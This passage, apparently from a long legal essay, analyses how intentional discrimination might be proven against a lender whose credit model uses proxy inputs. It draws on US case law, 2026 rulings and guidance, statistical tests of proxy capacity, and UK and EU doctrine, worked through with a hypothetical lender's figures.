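The plaintiff might prove that the input was not predictive, for instance by showing that the model makes no more errors on held-out loans without it. That would weaken the lender's explanation, although an analyst who honestly believed the input was predictive would only have been mistaken. Or the input might be predictive, but nobody checked until the complaint arrived. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper defended its dismissal of an older secretary by citing misconduct it discovered only during the lawsuit. The Supreme Court reasoned that the newspaper could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have. Likewise, a validation study done after the complaint could not have motivated the manager to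 choose the input, however sound its statistics.

Inconsistent treatment is another sign of intent. In Green's case, the Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. The equivalent for the lender is its staff dropping an equally useful input to protect group A's approvals. A reason that changes over time is also suspect. The credit statute entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so the lender's first explanation should exist in writing, and the applicant can compare it with the one its lawyers give later.

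Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a judge or jury that disbelieves the employer's stated reason may infer discrimination but does not have to. For example, an analyst who copied the lender's list of inputs from a previous employer's model, then invented the predictive justification to hide the copying, would have lied about his reason without discriminating. Still, under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), a claimant who has passed the first step and discredited the employer's reason will often need no further evidence to support a finding of discrimination.

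### Three cases in which the numbers counted

The Supreme Court also said in Green's case that statistics about a company's workforce could help show pretext. In three 1977 decisions, it considered how much statistics could prove by themselves.

In *Castaneda v. Partida*, Partida challenged the grand jury that had indicted him in Hidalgo County, Texas, where officials chose people to summon by personal judgement. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 339 (39%) of the 870 people summoned over 11 years. If officials had drawn names without regard to ethnicity, the expected number was about 688. The Court compared the shortfall of roughly 349 with the standard deviation, a measure of how far a count typically strays from the expected figure through chance alone. The standard deviation was about 12 people, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court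 wrote that, as a general rule for large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The state had offered little to explain the figures, and Partida won.

In *Teamsters v. United States*, the government accused a trucking company of a "pattern or practice" of discrimination, meaning that discrimination was its regular procedure, not an occasional lapse. Of the company's 6,472 employees, 5% were Black and 4% had Spanish surnames. Of its 1,828 long-distance drivers, who had the best-paid driving jobs, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. The company had hired all eight Black drivers after the lawsuit began. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination, which the Court said "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life." The company's general claim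 that it hired the best-qualified people did not rebut this evidence.

*Hazelwood School District v. United States* came closest to treating statistics as sufficient. The Court said that gross statistical disparities alone may, in a proper case, establish an initial case of a pattern or practice, which the employer must then answer. But it sent the case back because the lower courts had not settled what to compare. The suburban St Louis district hired 405 teachers in the two school years after the law began to cover public employers, and 15 of them were Black. With the city of St Louis included, the pool of available teachers was 15.4% Black, and the district should have hired about 62 Black teachers. Without the city, whose schools were trying to keep a half-Black teaching staff, the pool was 5.7% Black and the expected number was 23. The shortfall was about 6.5 standard deviations with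 the city included and about 1.7 without it.

### Why McCleskey's statistics failed

Ten years later, the Supreme Court limited the use of statistics to prove intent in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus and two colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. Among defendants charged with killing white people, 11% were sentenced to death, compared with 1% of those charged with killing Black people. The researchers collected 230 variables that might have explained the gap without discrimination. After they controlled for 39 of them, killing a white person still made a death sentence 4.3 times as likely. The defendant's race made much less difference, with a factor of 1.1.

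The trial judge thought the data were unreliable, partly because the researchers did not always know whether prosecutors had offered a plea bargain or how credible the witnesses were. The Supreme Court assumed the study was sound and still ruled against McCleskey, five votes to four. He had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and he had no evidence specific to that case. The Court had accepted statistics in jury selection and employment cases, but it said those involved fewer decision-makers and fewer relevant variables. Decision-makers in those cases also had a chance to explain the disparity, whereas Georgia had no practical way to explain the choices of hundreds of juries and prosecutors. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that somebody had abused it. Justice Powell, who wrote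 the opinion, later named it as the vote he most wished he could change, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*.

These distinctions mostly favour a claimant against the lender. A single model makes all the decisions, the lender can list every variable in it, and the staff who chose the variables can explain their choices. Kim and Eisler point out that an algorithm is an identifiable practice, unlike the separate judgements of many managers.

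But McCleskey also argued that Georgia's legislature had violated the Constitution by keeping the death penalty despite its unequal application. The Court answered that he had to show that legislators enacted or kept the law because of its expected racial effect. That part of the decision does apply to the lender. Even if its managers saw the approval rates every month and kept the model anyway, that alone would not prove intent under *Feeney*.

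### The lender's 15-point gap

The lender approved 60% of 8,000 applicants in group A and 45% of 2,000 in group B. Statisticians measure such a gap against its standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if group membership had nothing to do with approval. Overall the lender approved 5,700 of 10,000 people, a proportion of 0.57, so the standard error is

√(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0124,

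or 1.24 percentage points. Fifteen divided by 1.24 is about 12. By the rule of thumb in Castaneda, this is overwhelming.

The lender's expert would reply that the groups have different credit records and that a fair comparison sets like against like. Suppose the expert sorts all the applicants into two bands:

| Credit record | Group A applicants | Group A approved | Group B applicants | Group B approved |
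|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 4,800 | 3,840 (80%) | 680 | 530 (78%) |
| Weaker | 3,200 | 960 (30%) | 1,320 | 370 (28%) |
| All | 8,000 | 4,800 (60%) | 2,000 | 900 (45%) |

Within each band the gap is only 2 points. Most of the 15-point gap arises because about a third of group B has a stronger record, compared with 60% of group A. If the lender had approved group B at group A's rate in each band, it would have approved 940 people in group B, which leaves 40 of the 300 missing loans unexplained. With a standard error of 1.24 points, the 2-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors, or about 1.8 in a more exact band-by-band calculation. At 1.6, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, and few experts would call that significant.

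Neither figure shows what the lender intended. A gap of twelve standard errors rules out chance, but chance was never a likely explanation for the output of a fixed formula. Almost any lender that considered credit records would have produced a large gap among these applicants, whatever its managers wanted.

The small adjusted gap does not rule out intentional discrimination either. Without time at the current address as an input, the model would have approved 1,000 people in group B, 60 more than their credit records would predict. The manager's request turned that 3-point advantage into a 2-point shortfall. She deliberately caused 100 people to be denied loans, yet the adjusted gap is not statistically significant because it combines the effect of her input with the effects of everything else in the model.

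Adjusting for more variables would give an expert an even less useful answer. The model gives applicants with identical inputs the same estimate and therefore the same decision, so comparing only people who match on every input will show a gap of exactly zero, even if someone chose those inputs in order to discriminate. With a human loan officer, such an adjustment can reveal a preference that the paperwork does not account for. With a model, the argument has to be about which inputs it is fair to adjust for, and the expert should leave out any input whose selection is in dispute.

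Significance also depends heavily on the number of applicants. With 100 applicants in the same proportions, a 15-point gap would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so a small lender can pass the test despite a serious disparity. With a million applicants, a gap of half a point would be about four standard errors from zero, so a large lender can fail because of a trivial disparity.

The credit records may be tainted, meaning that discrimination helped produce them. If the lender used to charge group B higher interest, group B's borrowers would have missed more payments, and adjusting for missed payments would hide the effect of the overcharging. Other lenders might have done the same. Some of the difference may not come from any particular lender's decision. Banks and colleagues point to residential segregation, inherited wealth and unequal access to mainstream credit as reasons why ordinary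 financial data carry information about race.

All three possibilities weaken the claim that the 2-point gap is the "true" one, but some are more useful than others for proving intent. A court could consider the lender's own overcharging as part of its history, particularly if the managers knew about it when they chose to train on those records. Other companies' conduct and inherited inequality are very weak evidence of why this lender's staff acted as they did.

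### The Supreme Court's change of direction in 2026

One issue in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 April 2026, was how much weight courts should give to inherited disadvantage. After the 2020 census, Louisiana, where about a third of the people are Black, drew a map for its six seats in Congress with one majority-Black district. A federal judge held that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1982 to cover voting practices that result in unequal opportunity. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters sued, alleging that it had sorted people by race. The Supreme Court agreed with them, six to three.

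The majority reached that result by reinterpreting section 2. A court need not find intentional discrimination, the majority wrote, but the circumstances must support a "strong inference" that it occurred. In Louisiana, Black voters mostly support Democrats, and federal courts do not hear complaints that a map merely favours one party, so challengers have to separate race from party. They can use alternative maps that meet all of the state's lawful aims, including its partisan ones, and they must show that racial differences in voting persist after allowing for party preference. If either race or politics could explain a district's shape, the challengers have not proved their case.

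The evidence must also bear on present-day intentional discrimination. Past discrimination and current disparities that stem from "effects of societal discrimination" get "much less weight". The judge who had ruled against the first map relied partly on Louisiana's conduct before 1965 and set aside the lack of evidence of recent intentional discrimination. The majority held that she should have given that lack of evidence more weight than the pre-1965 conduct.

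Applied to lending, this approach would make claims hard to prove. Group membership and credit record overlap among the lender's applicants much as race and party do in Louisiana, and the claimant would have to separate them. The tainted records would be weak evidence unless the lender had recently tainted them itself. The instruction to ask group B for extra documents, which the lender dropped three years ago, would probably still matter because the same managers were in charge, but a similar instruction from the 1980s might not.

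In her dissent, Justice Kagan imagines a state with one circular, mostly Black district surrounded by mostly white ones. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices, adds one to each of six white districts, and says it wants six safe Republican seats. Black voters there are mostly Democrats, so no map can keep the district and also create those seats, and the challengers lose. She concludes that the majority has in effect restored a requirement to prove motive, which Congress had removed because such proof is "well-nigh impossible". Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* likewise argues that section 2 now only repeats the constitutional ban on purposeful discrimination. The majority denied requiring proof of intent and said a looser test would let people present partisan complaints as racial ones.

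Her objection is at least as strong for lending. A lender can describe its commercial aims as narrowly as it likes, so if a court accepts whatever aim the model serves, every model will look justified. A court could guard against this by asking whether anyone at the lender stated the aim before building the model.

### The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII

Six weeks later, government lawyers applied the same reasoning to employment. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, they advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Like the FTC's commissioners, they objected that such liability pushes companies to balance their results by race, as New Haven did when it discarded a firefighters' promotion exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate impact can therefore survive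 only as a means of finding cases in which there is a strong inference of intentional discrimination. They proposed three corrections:

- **Business necessity.** An employer need show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to relate to the job.
- **Causation.** The worker must show, from the first court filing onwards, that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or other practices did not.
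- **Alternatives.** The worker must prove that another available practice would serve the employer equally well, including on cost, and have less unequal effects. If this is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

An employer with a model that ranks job applicants would have little trouble under such a test, because almost any model that predicts something about performance is "helpful". The worker would have to prove that the model, rather than the mix of people who applied, caused the gap, and then produce a better model.

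The lawyers wrote that statistics can still be one factor from which to infer intent, citing both *Arlington Heights* and *Teamsters*, and that the strength of the inference depends partly on the employer's reason for the practice. Their hardest problem was *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court did not require intent. They responded that there had been at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. Such timing counts as evidence of purpose under *Arlington Heights*, and it makes their account of the facts plausible. But the Court in *Griggs* did not rest its decision on any such risk.

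The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* sets out the main criticisms of the opinion. Callais does not govern employment, because it concerned the Voting Rights Act and the Fifteenth Amendment, which deals with racial discrimination in voting. The opinion also draws on *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), but Congress overrode part of that decision in 1991 and required employers to prove that a challenged practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business ...". The government lawyers read "necessity" as convenience, relying partly on an 1819 case in which the Court remarked that "necessary" often means no more than useful. That case is a weak basis for interpreting a statute in which Congress was trying to restore a stricter standard.

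Supporters of the opinion think the courts will eventually agree with it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) welcomes it as an invitation to "update" *Griggs* as *Callais* updated the older voting cases. It predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate-impact claims, which would put the constitutional question before judges.

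### What binds a court, and what Texas left open

Until that happens, a judge in an employment case has to follow the 1991 statute and the Supreme Court's decisions under it. The June opinion guides federal agencies, and Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule it. Lower courts, however, must follow Callais in cases under section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The Volokh Conspiracy post interprets a Supreme Court order of 2 June, in *Allen v. Milligan*, as extending Callais to equal protection claims. Neither ruling requires a judge to use the "strong inference" test for a private lender.

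According to Banks and colleagues, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 12 June that the credit statute creates no disparate-impact liability. This supports the CFPB's April rule, but it does not bind judges or change how plaintiffs can prove intent. A group B applicant who sues the lender for disparate treatment can still rely on the approval rates, the version history, the manager's messages and any false explanation.

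The Texas wording, "not sufficient by itself", is close to that of Arlington Heights, where the Supreme Court wrote that impact alone "is not determinative" without a very stark pattern. Under both, the lender's 15-point gap is admissible but not enough on its own to prove intent.

The federal and Texas rules may differ in extreme cases. A federal court can treat gross disparities as enough for an initial case, as in Hazelwood, or infer intent directly from a pattern like the one in Tuskegee. The Texas wording has no exception for stark patterns, so a defendant would argue that no disparity, however large, is enough. The attorney general could reply that an expert who has ruled out the innocent explanations is offering more than a disparate impact "by itself". No court has settled this, but the attorney general's reading seems better because the expert's evidence addresses why the gap exists,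 not just whether it does.

The Texas statute also does not require a "strong inference" or an alternative model. The attorney general would presumably have to prove that intent is more likely than not, the ordinary civil standard, and could combine the gap with the Monday report and the Wednesday request to do so. The manager could still answer that time at the current address is a lawful, useful fact about a borrower that happens to be less favourable to group B.

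## When does using a proxy variable amount to intentional discrimination?

That answer would defeat most claims, because a lender may use almost any fact that predicts repayment and does not name a protected trait. It fails if the manager used time at the current address as a proxy for belonging to group B. A statistician can measure how much an input reveals about a group, but a court also has to decide why someone put it in the model.

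### The Regulation B comment

Since July 2026, the official commentary to Regulation B has allowed lenders to use neutral criteria unless the criteria "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and were "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people because of those characteristics. A claimant therefore has to show both that a criterion works as a proxy and that the lender meant it to favour or harm a group. The words "designed or applied" cover both an analyst who chooses an input to exclude a protected group and a manager who inherits an input chosen for legitimate reasons but keeps it to exclude that group.

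The CFPB did not say how closely a criterion must track a trait before it functions as a proxy. The lender could therefore argue that time at the current address is too weakly linked to group B to qualify, whatever the manager intended. Accepting that argument would be odd, because the statute bars discrimination on the basis of a protected trait. A manager who turns away 100 people to keep group B's numbers down has done that, even if her method was imprecise. Elsewhere in its explanation, the bureau described the unlawful policies more simply, as neutral ones that lenders "adopt as proxies for intentional discrimination", which emphasizes the reason for adopting them.

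A neighbouring comment on credit scoring is more useful to the lender. It used to end with a warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could still fail the effects test. The bureau deleted the warning but kept a statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". The only exception it mentions is a system that staff combine with their own discretion. A defendant will quote that statement, but it describes how a finished system handles applicants, while the word "designed" in the proxy comment covers the conduct of the people who built it.

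The bureau left courts to decide the value of statistics, including those showing that a lender lags behind its peers in applications or loans. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race or ethnicity to check their own compliance, because it considered that guidance too detailed for a regulation.

### The Justice Department's version

The Justice Department had used the comment's key phrase nine months earlier, in guidance for organisations that receive federal money. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo on the guidance, *DOJ Expands Views on Unlawful DEI* (2025), the department considers neutral criteria legally problematic if an organisation selects them because they "correlate with, replicate, or are used as substitutes for" protected traits, or if it implements them with intent to advantage or disadvantage people because of such traits.

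The first situation seems broader than the Regulation B comment. Suppose an analyst believes that group B defaults more often, cannot use group membership, and picks an input because it identifies group B. He has selected it because it correlates with the trait, but he would say that he wanted fewer defaults and had nothing against group B. He should lose under either text. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held that this was sex discrimination even though the generalisation was true. Choosing an input to identify group B indirectly applies the same kind of generalisation.

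The department's examples mostly concern programmes meant to help minorities (discussed in a later section), such as recruitment in areas "chosen primarily because of their racial or ethnic composition". The wording applies equally to a lender that avoids an area for the same reason, although "primarily" demands more than the motivating factor test. The guidance also recommends that organisations document their legitimate reasons and examine neutral criteria for proxy effects, but the Justice Department (2025) described these best practices as non-binding when it announced the guidance.

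### Language and ethnicity in *Hernandez*

The Supreme Court considered a close proxy for ethnicity in *Hernandez v. New York* (1991). A Brooklyn prosecutor had removed several Latino people from a jury panel. He said that two of them spoke Spanish and he doubted they would accept the official interpreter's version of Spanish testimony. They had hesitated and looked away when he asked whether they could. The defendant, Dionisio Hernandez, argued that excluding people for speaking Spanish amounted to excluding Latinos.

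The Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Kennedy's opinion, for four justices, treated the explanation as neutral because it rested on the two jurors' answers and manner, not on their language or ethnicity alone. The judge could still weigh the unequal effect in deciding whether the explanation was a pretext, but he had believed the prosecutor, who had volunteered his reasons and whose own witnesses were Latino. Kennedy also wrote that in some communities language might have to count as a surrogate for race, and that a policy of striking everybody who spoke a given language could be a pretext. Justice O'Connor, joined by Justice Scalia, took a narrower view of discrimination, under which a strike is lawful unless race is the reason for it, however closely the stated reason correlates with race.

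The distinction between individual answers and a blanket policy is awkward for the lender, because its model applies the same treatment to everyone who moved last year. That is closer to the policy that worried Kennedy. But the prosecutor's policy would have been suspicious because it ignored the circumstances that could justify it, whereas a lender can check whether moving predicts default among its own borrowers. If the lender did so before choosing the input, its explanation is much more credible.

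### Three meanings of "proxy"

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), by the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, surveys competing definitions of the term. Some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

Under the loosest definition, a proxy is any input that correlates strongly with a protected trait. The correlation is easy to measure, but the definition covers most of the inputs lenders use. Income, debts and credit scores all differ between racial groups in the United States, and a lender that dropped every such input would have little left to judge borrowers by.

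Under a narrower, causal definition, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is associated with the protected trait. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a bank whose model predicts default from two facts, a change of surname and the number of joint accounts. Each explains half of the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the predictive power of both inputs falls to zero, because they had predicted default only by identifying divorced people.

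Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz take a related view in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They say proxy discrimination occurs when a neutral practice is useful to the person adopting it at least partly because it falls more heavily on a protected group. Their definition does not require intent. They think AI systems will almost inevitably discriminate in this way when a forbidden trait is predictive and the model has no better data to capture what the trait predicts, because the model will learn to use substitutes for the trait without being told to.

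Finally, an input can be a proxy in the purposive sense, meaning that somebody chose it for its link to the trait. This is the sense that matters under an intent standard, and it does not depend on the others. Time at the current address correlates only weakly with group B, and it may have its own causal link to default, because people sometimes move after losing a job. It is still a proxy in the purposive sense if the manager asked for it in order to reduce group B's approvals.

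### Strong proxies that were lawful and a weak one that was not

In *Feeney*, the Supreme Court upheld a veterans' preference that favoured an almost entirely male group, which shows that a proxy can correlate closely with sex without its use being intentional discrimination. Regulation B's commentary provides a milder example. As Fagan notes, it lets a lender ask for credit information even if that information indirectly discloses an applicant's marital status. The 2026 amendments did not change that comment.

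In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), whether the employer had discriminated by age depended on why it considered an employee's pension status. The company fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before his pension was due to vest after ten years' service. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because age and length of service are different. It left open the possibility that an employer would be discriminating by age if it targeted people near their pensions because it assumed they were old.

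*Hunter v. Underwood* (1985) is the best example of a weak proxy with a proven purpose. Alabama's constitutional convention of 1901 took the vote from people convicted of various offences, including any "crime involving moral turpitude". The president of the convention had openly described its aim as establishing white supremacy. Two residents, one of them white, sued after losing the vote for passing bad cheques. By 1903 the provision had disenfranchised about ten times as many Black people as white people. By the time of the lawsuit the difference was much smaller, with Black residents in two large counties at least 1.7 times as likely as white ones to lose the vote over offences that did not lead to prison. The Court unanimously struck the provision down because of its purpose, even though it also disenfranchised some white people and had become less effective at excluding Black voters.

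### Measuring what an input reveals

Companies and investigators still need some way to sort inputs. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test of proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover the protected trait from the input. Sharma works at Upstart, an American company whose models assess loan applicants for lenders. Upstart funded the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

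The analyst divides an input's values into regions, such as individual schools or tenths of the income range, and calculates the share of applicants in each region who belong to the group. The highest share is the input's proxy capacity, and the input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold *T*. Sharma uses the highest share instead of an average because a flexible model can treat people in one small region differently.

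The threshold has to allow for the size of the group. If the rule were simply 95%, a group making up half of the applicants would need evidence that multiplied the odds of membership by 19. A group making up 3% would need a factor of about 614, so almost nothing would ever count as a proxy for it. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, *B*, and derives the threshold from it. *B* is how many times more common the region is among group members than among everyone else. With *p* as the group's share of applicants, the threshold is

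*T* = *Bp* / (1 − *p* + *Bp*).

Group B makes up 20% of the lender's 10,000 applicants, so *p* = 0.2. If the lender chooses *B* = 10, then *T* = 2 / (0.8 + 2), or about 0.71. Suppose the model has an input for the applicant's secondary school, and 80 applicants attended one particular school. If 60 of them are from group B, the group's share is 75%, which is above the threshold. The implied *B* is 12, because 3% of group B attended the school (60 of 2,000), compared with 0.25% of group A (20 of 8,000).

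For time at the current address, suppose 40% of group B and 25% of group A moved in the past year. Then 800 of the 2,800 recent movers, or 29%, belong to group B, and the implied *B* is only 1.6. The input passes easily, even though the manager requested it in order to exclude people.

An ordinary correlation would barely distinguish these two inputs. Group B's correlation is 0.12 with attending that school and 0.13 with moving recently. Sharma found the same weakness in simulations with 10,000 records. When group members were concentrated in one band of an input's values, the correlation stayed near 0.02 even as the share in the most revealing region rose to 86%.

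Applying the same arithmetic to the decided cases shows how little the strength of a proxy has to do with its legality:

| Criterion | Group it marks | Implied *B* | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran status in *Feeney* | Men | About 49, if half of adults were men | Yes |
| The lender's 75% school | Group B | 12 | Depends on why the lender uses it |
| Minor convictions in *Hunter*, at the time of the lawsuit | Black residents | At least 1.7 | No |
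| Moving in the past year | Group B | 1.6 | Depends on why the lender uses it |

It is also not obvious what *B* should be. Sharma used 19 in the simulations and 3 on real census data from California. At 3, education counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race", because 29% of people without a high-school diploma were in that category and the threshold was 28%. At 10, the threshold would have been 57%, and education would not have counted as a proxy. Sharma suggests that lenders can calibrate *B* using inputs such as credit scores, which differ between groups but which the industry does not regard as proxies. This is practical, but it relies on existing practice to decide what is suspicious, and a claimant would have good reason to object.

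An analyst who searches hundreds of schools for the highest share will also find some small schools with high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the share. For a school with 80 applicants, that estimate is about 66%, below the 71% threshold. The lender would need roughly 500 applicants from the school, in the same proportions, before this test flagged it.

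Lenders usually do not know applicants' race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates blur the differences between regions, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate. The correction breaks down when the input is a postcode, because the estimate of race already depends on where the applicant lives. This is a serious gap because postcode is the proxy people worry about most.

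The test also examines each input separately. Five inputs that each multiplied the odds by 1.6 would together multiply them by about 10.5 if they were independent within each group. That would cross the lender's threshold, though each input on its own falls well below it. Sharma acknowledges that the test does not cover such combinations, and that in lending they may be essential for predicting repayment.

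Even a high score does not prove a discriminatory purpose. It shows that somebody could have used the school to identify group B, and it gives an investigator a reason to ask how the school became an input. If the lender ran the test before launch, the result is also evidence of what its staff knew. A low score is even weaker as a defence, as the manager's request for time at the current address shows.

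### Measuring what an input adds

Another test checks the lender's explanation that it uses the input to predict default. If that is true, adding the input to a model that already includes the uncontroversial inputs should improve the predictions.

Suppose the lender tests its models on 5,000 old loans that were not used to train them. A model using only income, debts and missed payments predicts 4,400 of the outcomes correctly. Adding the school raises this to 4,401, which is no real improvement. Adding time at the current address instead raises it to 4,430. The school looks superfluous, which weakens the lender's explanation for including it. The address seems useful, so an honest manager would have had a reason to include it.

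Fagan argues that knowingly using a proxy amounts to discrimination if other inputs serve the lender's goal just as well and the proxy's only remaining effect is to screen for a protected trait. He treats such use as close to proof of intent because someone who keeps an input with no other effect must want that effect. He applies this reasoning mainly to near-perfect proxies, assuming that a strong link is easy to notice. For example, a college that admits students partly by high school has more difficulty claiming innocence after it learns that some schools are almost entirely of one race.

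The inference is strong if a person selected a short list of inputs by hand. It is much weaker if the analysts loaded 900 columns from a data supplier and let the model determine which ones mattered, because a dataset that large normally includes useless columns. Knowing about the effect is also not enough to prove intent under *Feeney*. The test can rule out one innocent explanation, but the lender may still have others, such as a vendor's default setting.

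Results also depend on which other inputs are already in the model. If postcode and school carry much the same information, either will seem unnecessary while the other is there, but the lender might make 25 fewer correct predictions if it dropped both. An expert therefore has to decide which inputs are legitimate before measuring anything, and the parties will probably disagree about that choice.

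A deeper problem is that an input can improve accuracy because it is a proxy. In Fagan's bank, surname changes and joint accounts would easily pass the test, since together they explained every default. To detect this, a statistician can add the protected trait to an experimental copy of the model and check whether the input still contributes. If it doesn't, the input works only through the trait. Sharma reports a Federal Reserve definition of a proxy along these lines and considers it a limitation that the answer changes with the prediction task. In a lawsuit that seems more like an advantage, because the lender has claimed that the input predicts default and the experiment addresses that claim. However, lenders are generally barred from collecting most protected traits for ordinary consumer loans except to test themselves, so the experiment may again have to rely on estimates.

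If the input predicts outcomes only through its link to group membership, the lender has in effect been scoring people by group. But that doesn't prove anyone intended it. The model may have found the link by itself, as Prince and Schwarcz predict, and the analysts may never have tested for it.

### Fagan's caps

Fagan proposes a more mechanical test, in which courts compare models by their total proxy power, meaning how much a protected trait indirectly explains the outcomes that a model predicts. If two models are equally accurate, he argues, the law should prefer the one with less proxy power. In one of his examples, a model based on credit scores and a model based on digital traces, such as a borrower's device and email address, are both 95% accurate. The first has a proxy power of 0.08 for race and the second has 0.05, so under his test the lender should use the second.

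When models are too similar to distinguish reliably, he suggests capping proxy power. A model with proxy power below, say, 5% would be acceptable, and a lender using it could stop looking for a better one. Legislators could adjust the cap as they learned more. He expects caps to suit stable fields such as lending and university admissions better than hiring, where the link between a candidate's traits and later performance changes more quickly. Caps would spare courts a detailed analysis of each model and remove proxies that add only slightly to accuracy but produce large disparities.

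One of Fagan's measures of proxy power can miss strong proxies. The analyst records how much of the variation in repayment the model explains, then adds race and records the increase. If the share rises from 65% to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%. But this increase shows only what race can explain beyond the model's other inputs. If those inputs include excellent proxies for race, they already capture that information, so adding race changes almost nothing. In Fagan's bank example, the two proxies explain 100% of the variation and adding marital status leaves it at 100%, so the model scores zero and would pass any cap on proxy power.

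He also describes another measure, total proxy power, which multiplies each input's correlation with the trait by its importance to the predictions and adds up the results. It would give the bank's model a high score, as it should. It would also rank the invented lender's inputs differently from Sharma's test. The school identifies group B sharply but hardly affects the predictions, so it adds almost nothing to the total. Time at the current address adds more because the model relies on it. This ranking is probably more useful to someone investigating the lender's missing loans.

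Fagan wrote when lenders still had to answer for unjustified effects, and he considers intentions mostly irrelevant to choosing the least harmful method. A cap would need new legislation to bind the lender today. Even then, it would not settle an intent claim, because a manager could add an input to exclude group B and stay under 5%, while a lender with no intent to discriminate could exceed it. At most, if the whole industry followed a cap, investigators could ask a lender that knowingly departed from that norm to explain why.

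### Britain and the European Union

British and European judges ask a different question about proxies that match a protected trait exactly. Direct discrimination, their counterpart to disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. If the criterion is the trait under another name, nobody has to prove intent, and the defendant usually cannot justify it. (Age is the main exception.)

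The council lost *James v Eastleigh*, the swimming pool case, because pension age depended on sex. In 2009 the UK Supreme Court ruled similarly, by five votes to four, against JFS, a Jewish school in London. The school gave priority to children whom the Chief Rabbi's office recognised as Jewish, either by descent from a Jewish mother or through an approved conversion. The majority held that this was direct race discrimination, although the school's motives were religious.

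For the use of a proxy to count as direct discrimination, everyone it disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though it need not affect the whole group. When a Northern Irish bakery refused to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage", the UK Supreme Court held in 2018 that it had not directly discriminated by sexual orientation, since people of any orientation may support gay marriage. By contrast, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, but everyone an employer rejects for being pregnant is a woman. The court added that her claim did not depend on showing fault.

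In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth apply this reasoning to software and argue that some models discriminate directly. A model that marks down graduates of women's colleges is a clear candidate, even if its developers never noticed that it did so. Lawyers had tended to treat biased models as indirect discrimination, the European relative of disparate impact, which a company can justify. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), Hilde Weerts and colleagues divide the proof into two parts: whether the input, or a combination of inputs, can stand in for the trait, and whether the model actually uses it that way. Sharma took the idea of proxy capacity from them but used a much lower standard. A school at 75% exceeds the lender's threshold of 71%, but a British court would not call it an exact proxy for group B.

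Using an inexact proxy can still be direct discrimination, but then the reason for using it matters. A Danish car-finance company, Jyske Finans, asked a borrower for extra identification because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. In 2017 the European court held that this was not ethnic discrimination, since a country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a complaint by a woman who was not Roma against a Bulgarian electricity company. The company hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where it said people tampered with them, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept the practice for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents, and it left the Bulgarian judge to decide whether it had. The company's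 remarks that Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering counted against it.

In Britain, the manager who wanted fewer group B customers would have discriminated directly, because the trait significantly influenced her decision. The colleague who kept the input for accuracy would not have, but the effect on group B would still be indirect discrimination unless the lender could justify it. A claimant could also prove the manager's purpose more easily in Britain. Once the claimant had established facts from which a court could infer discrimination, such as the approval figures and the timing of the request, the lender would have to prove that group B had played no part in the manager's request. In an American court, the burden of proof would stay with the claimant.

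## What can the choice of training data and prediction target show?

The lender's finished model still takes time at the current address as an input, so an investigator can find it and ask who wanted it there. Choices about the training data are harder to spot. An analyst who deletes a few thousand old loans before training changes the model's decisions without changing its list of inputs.

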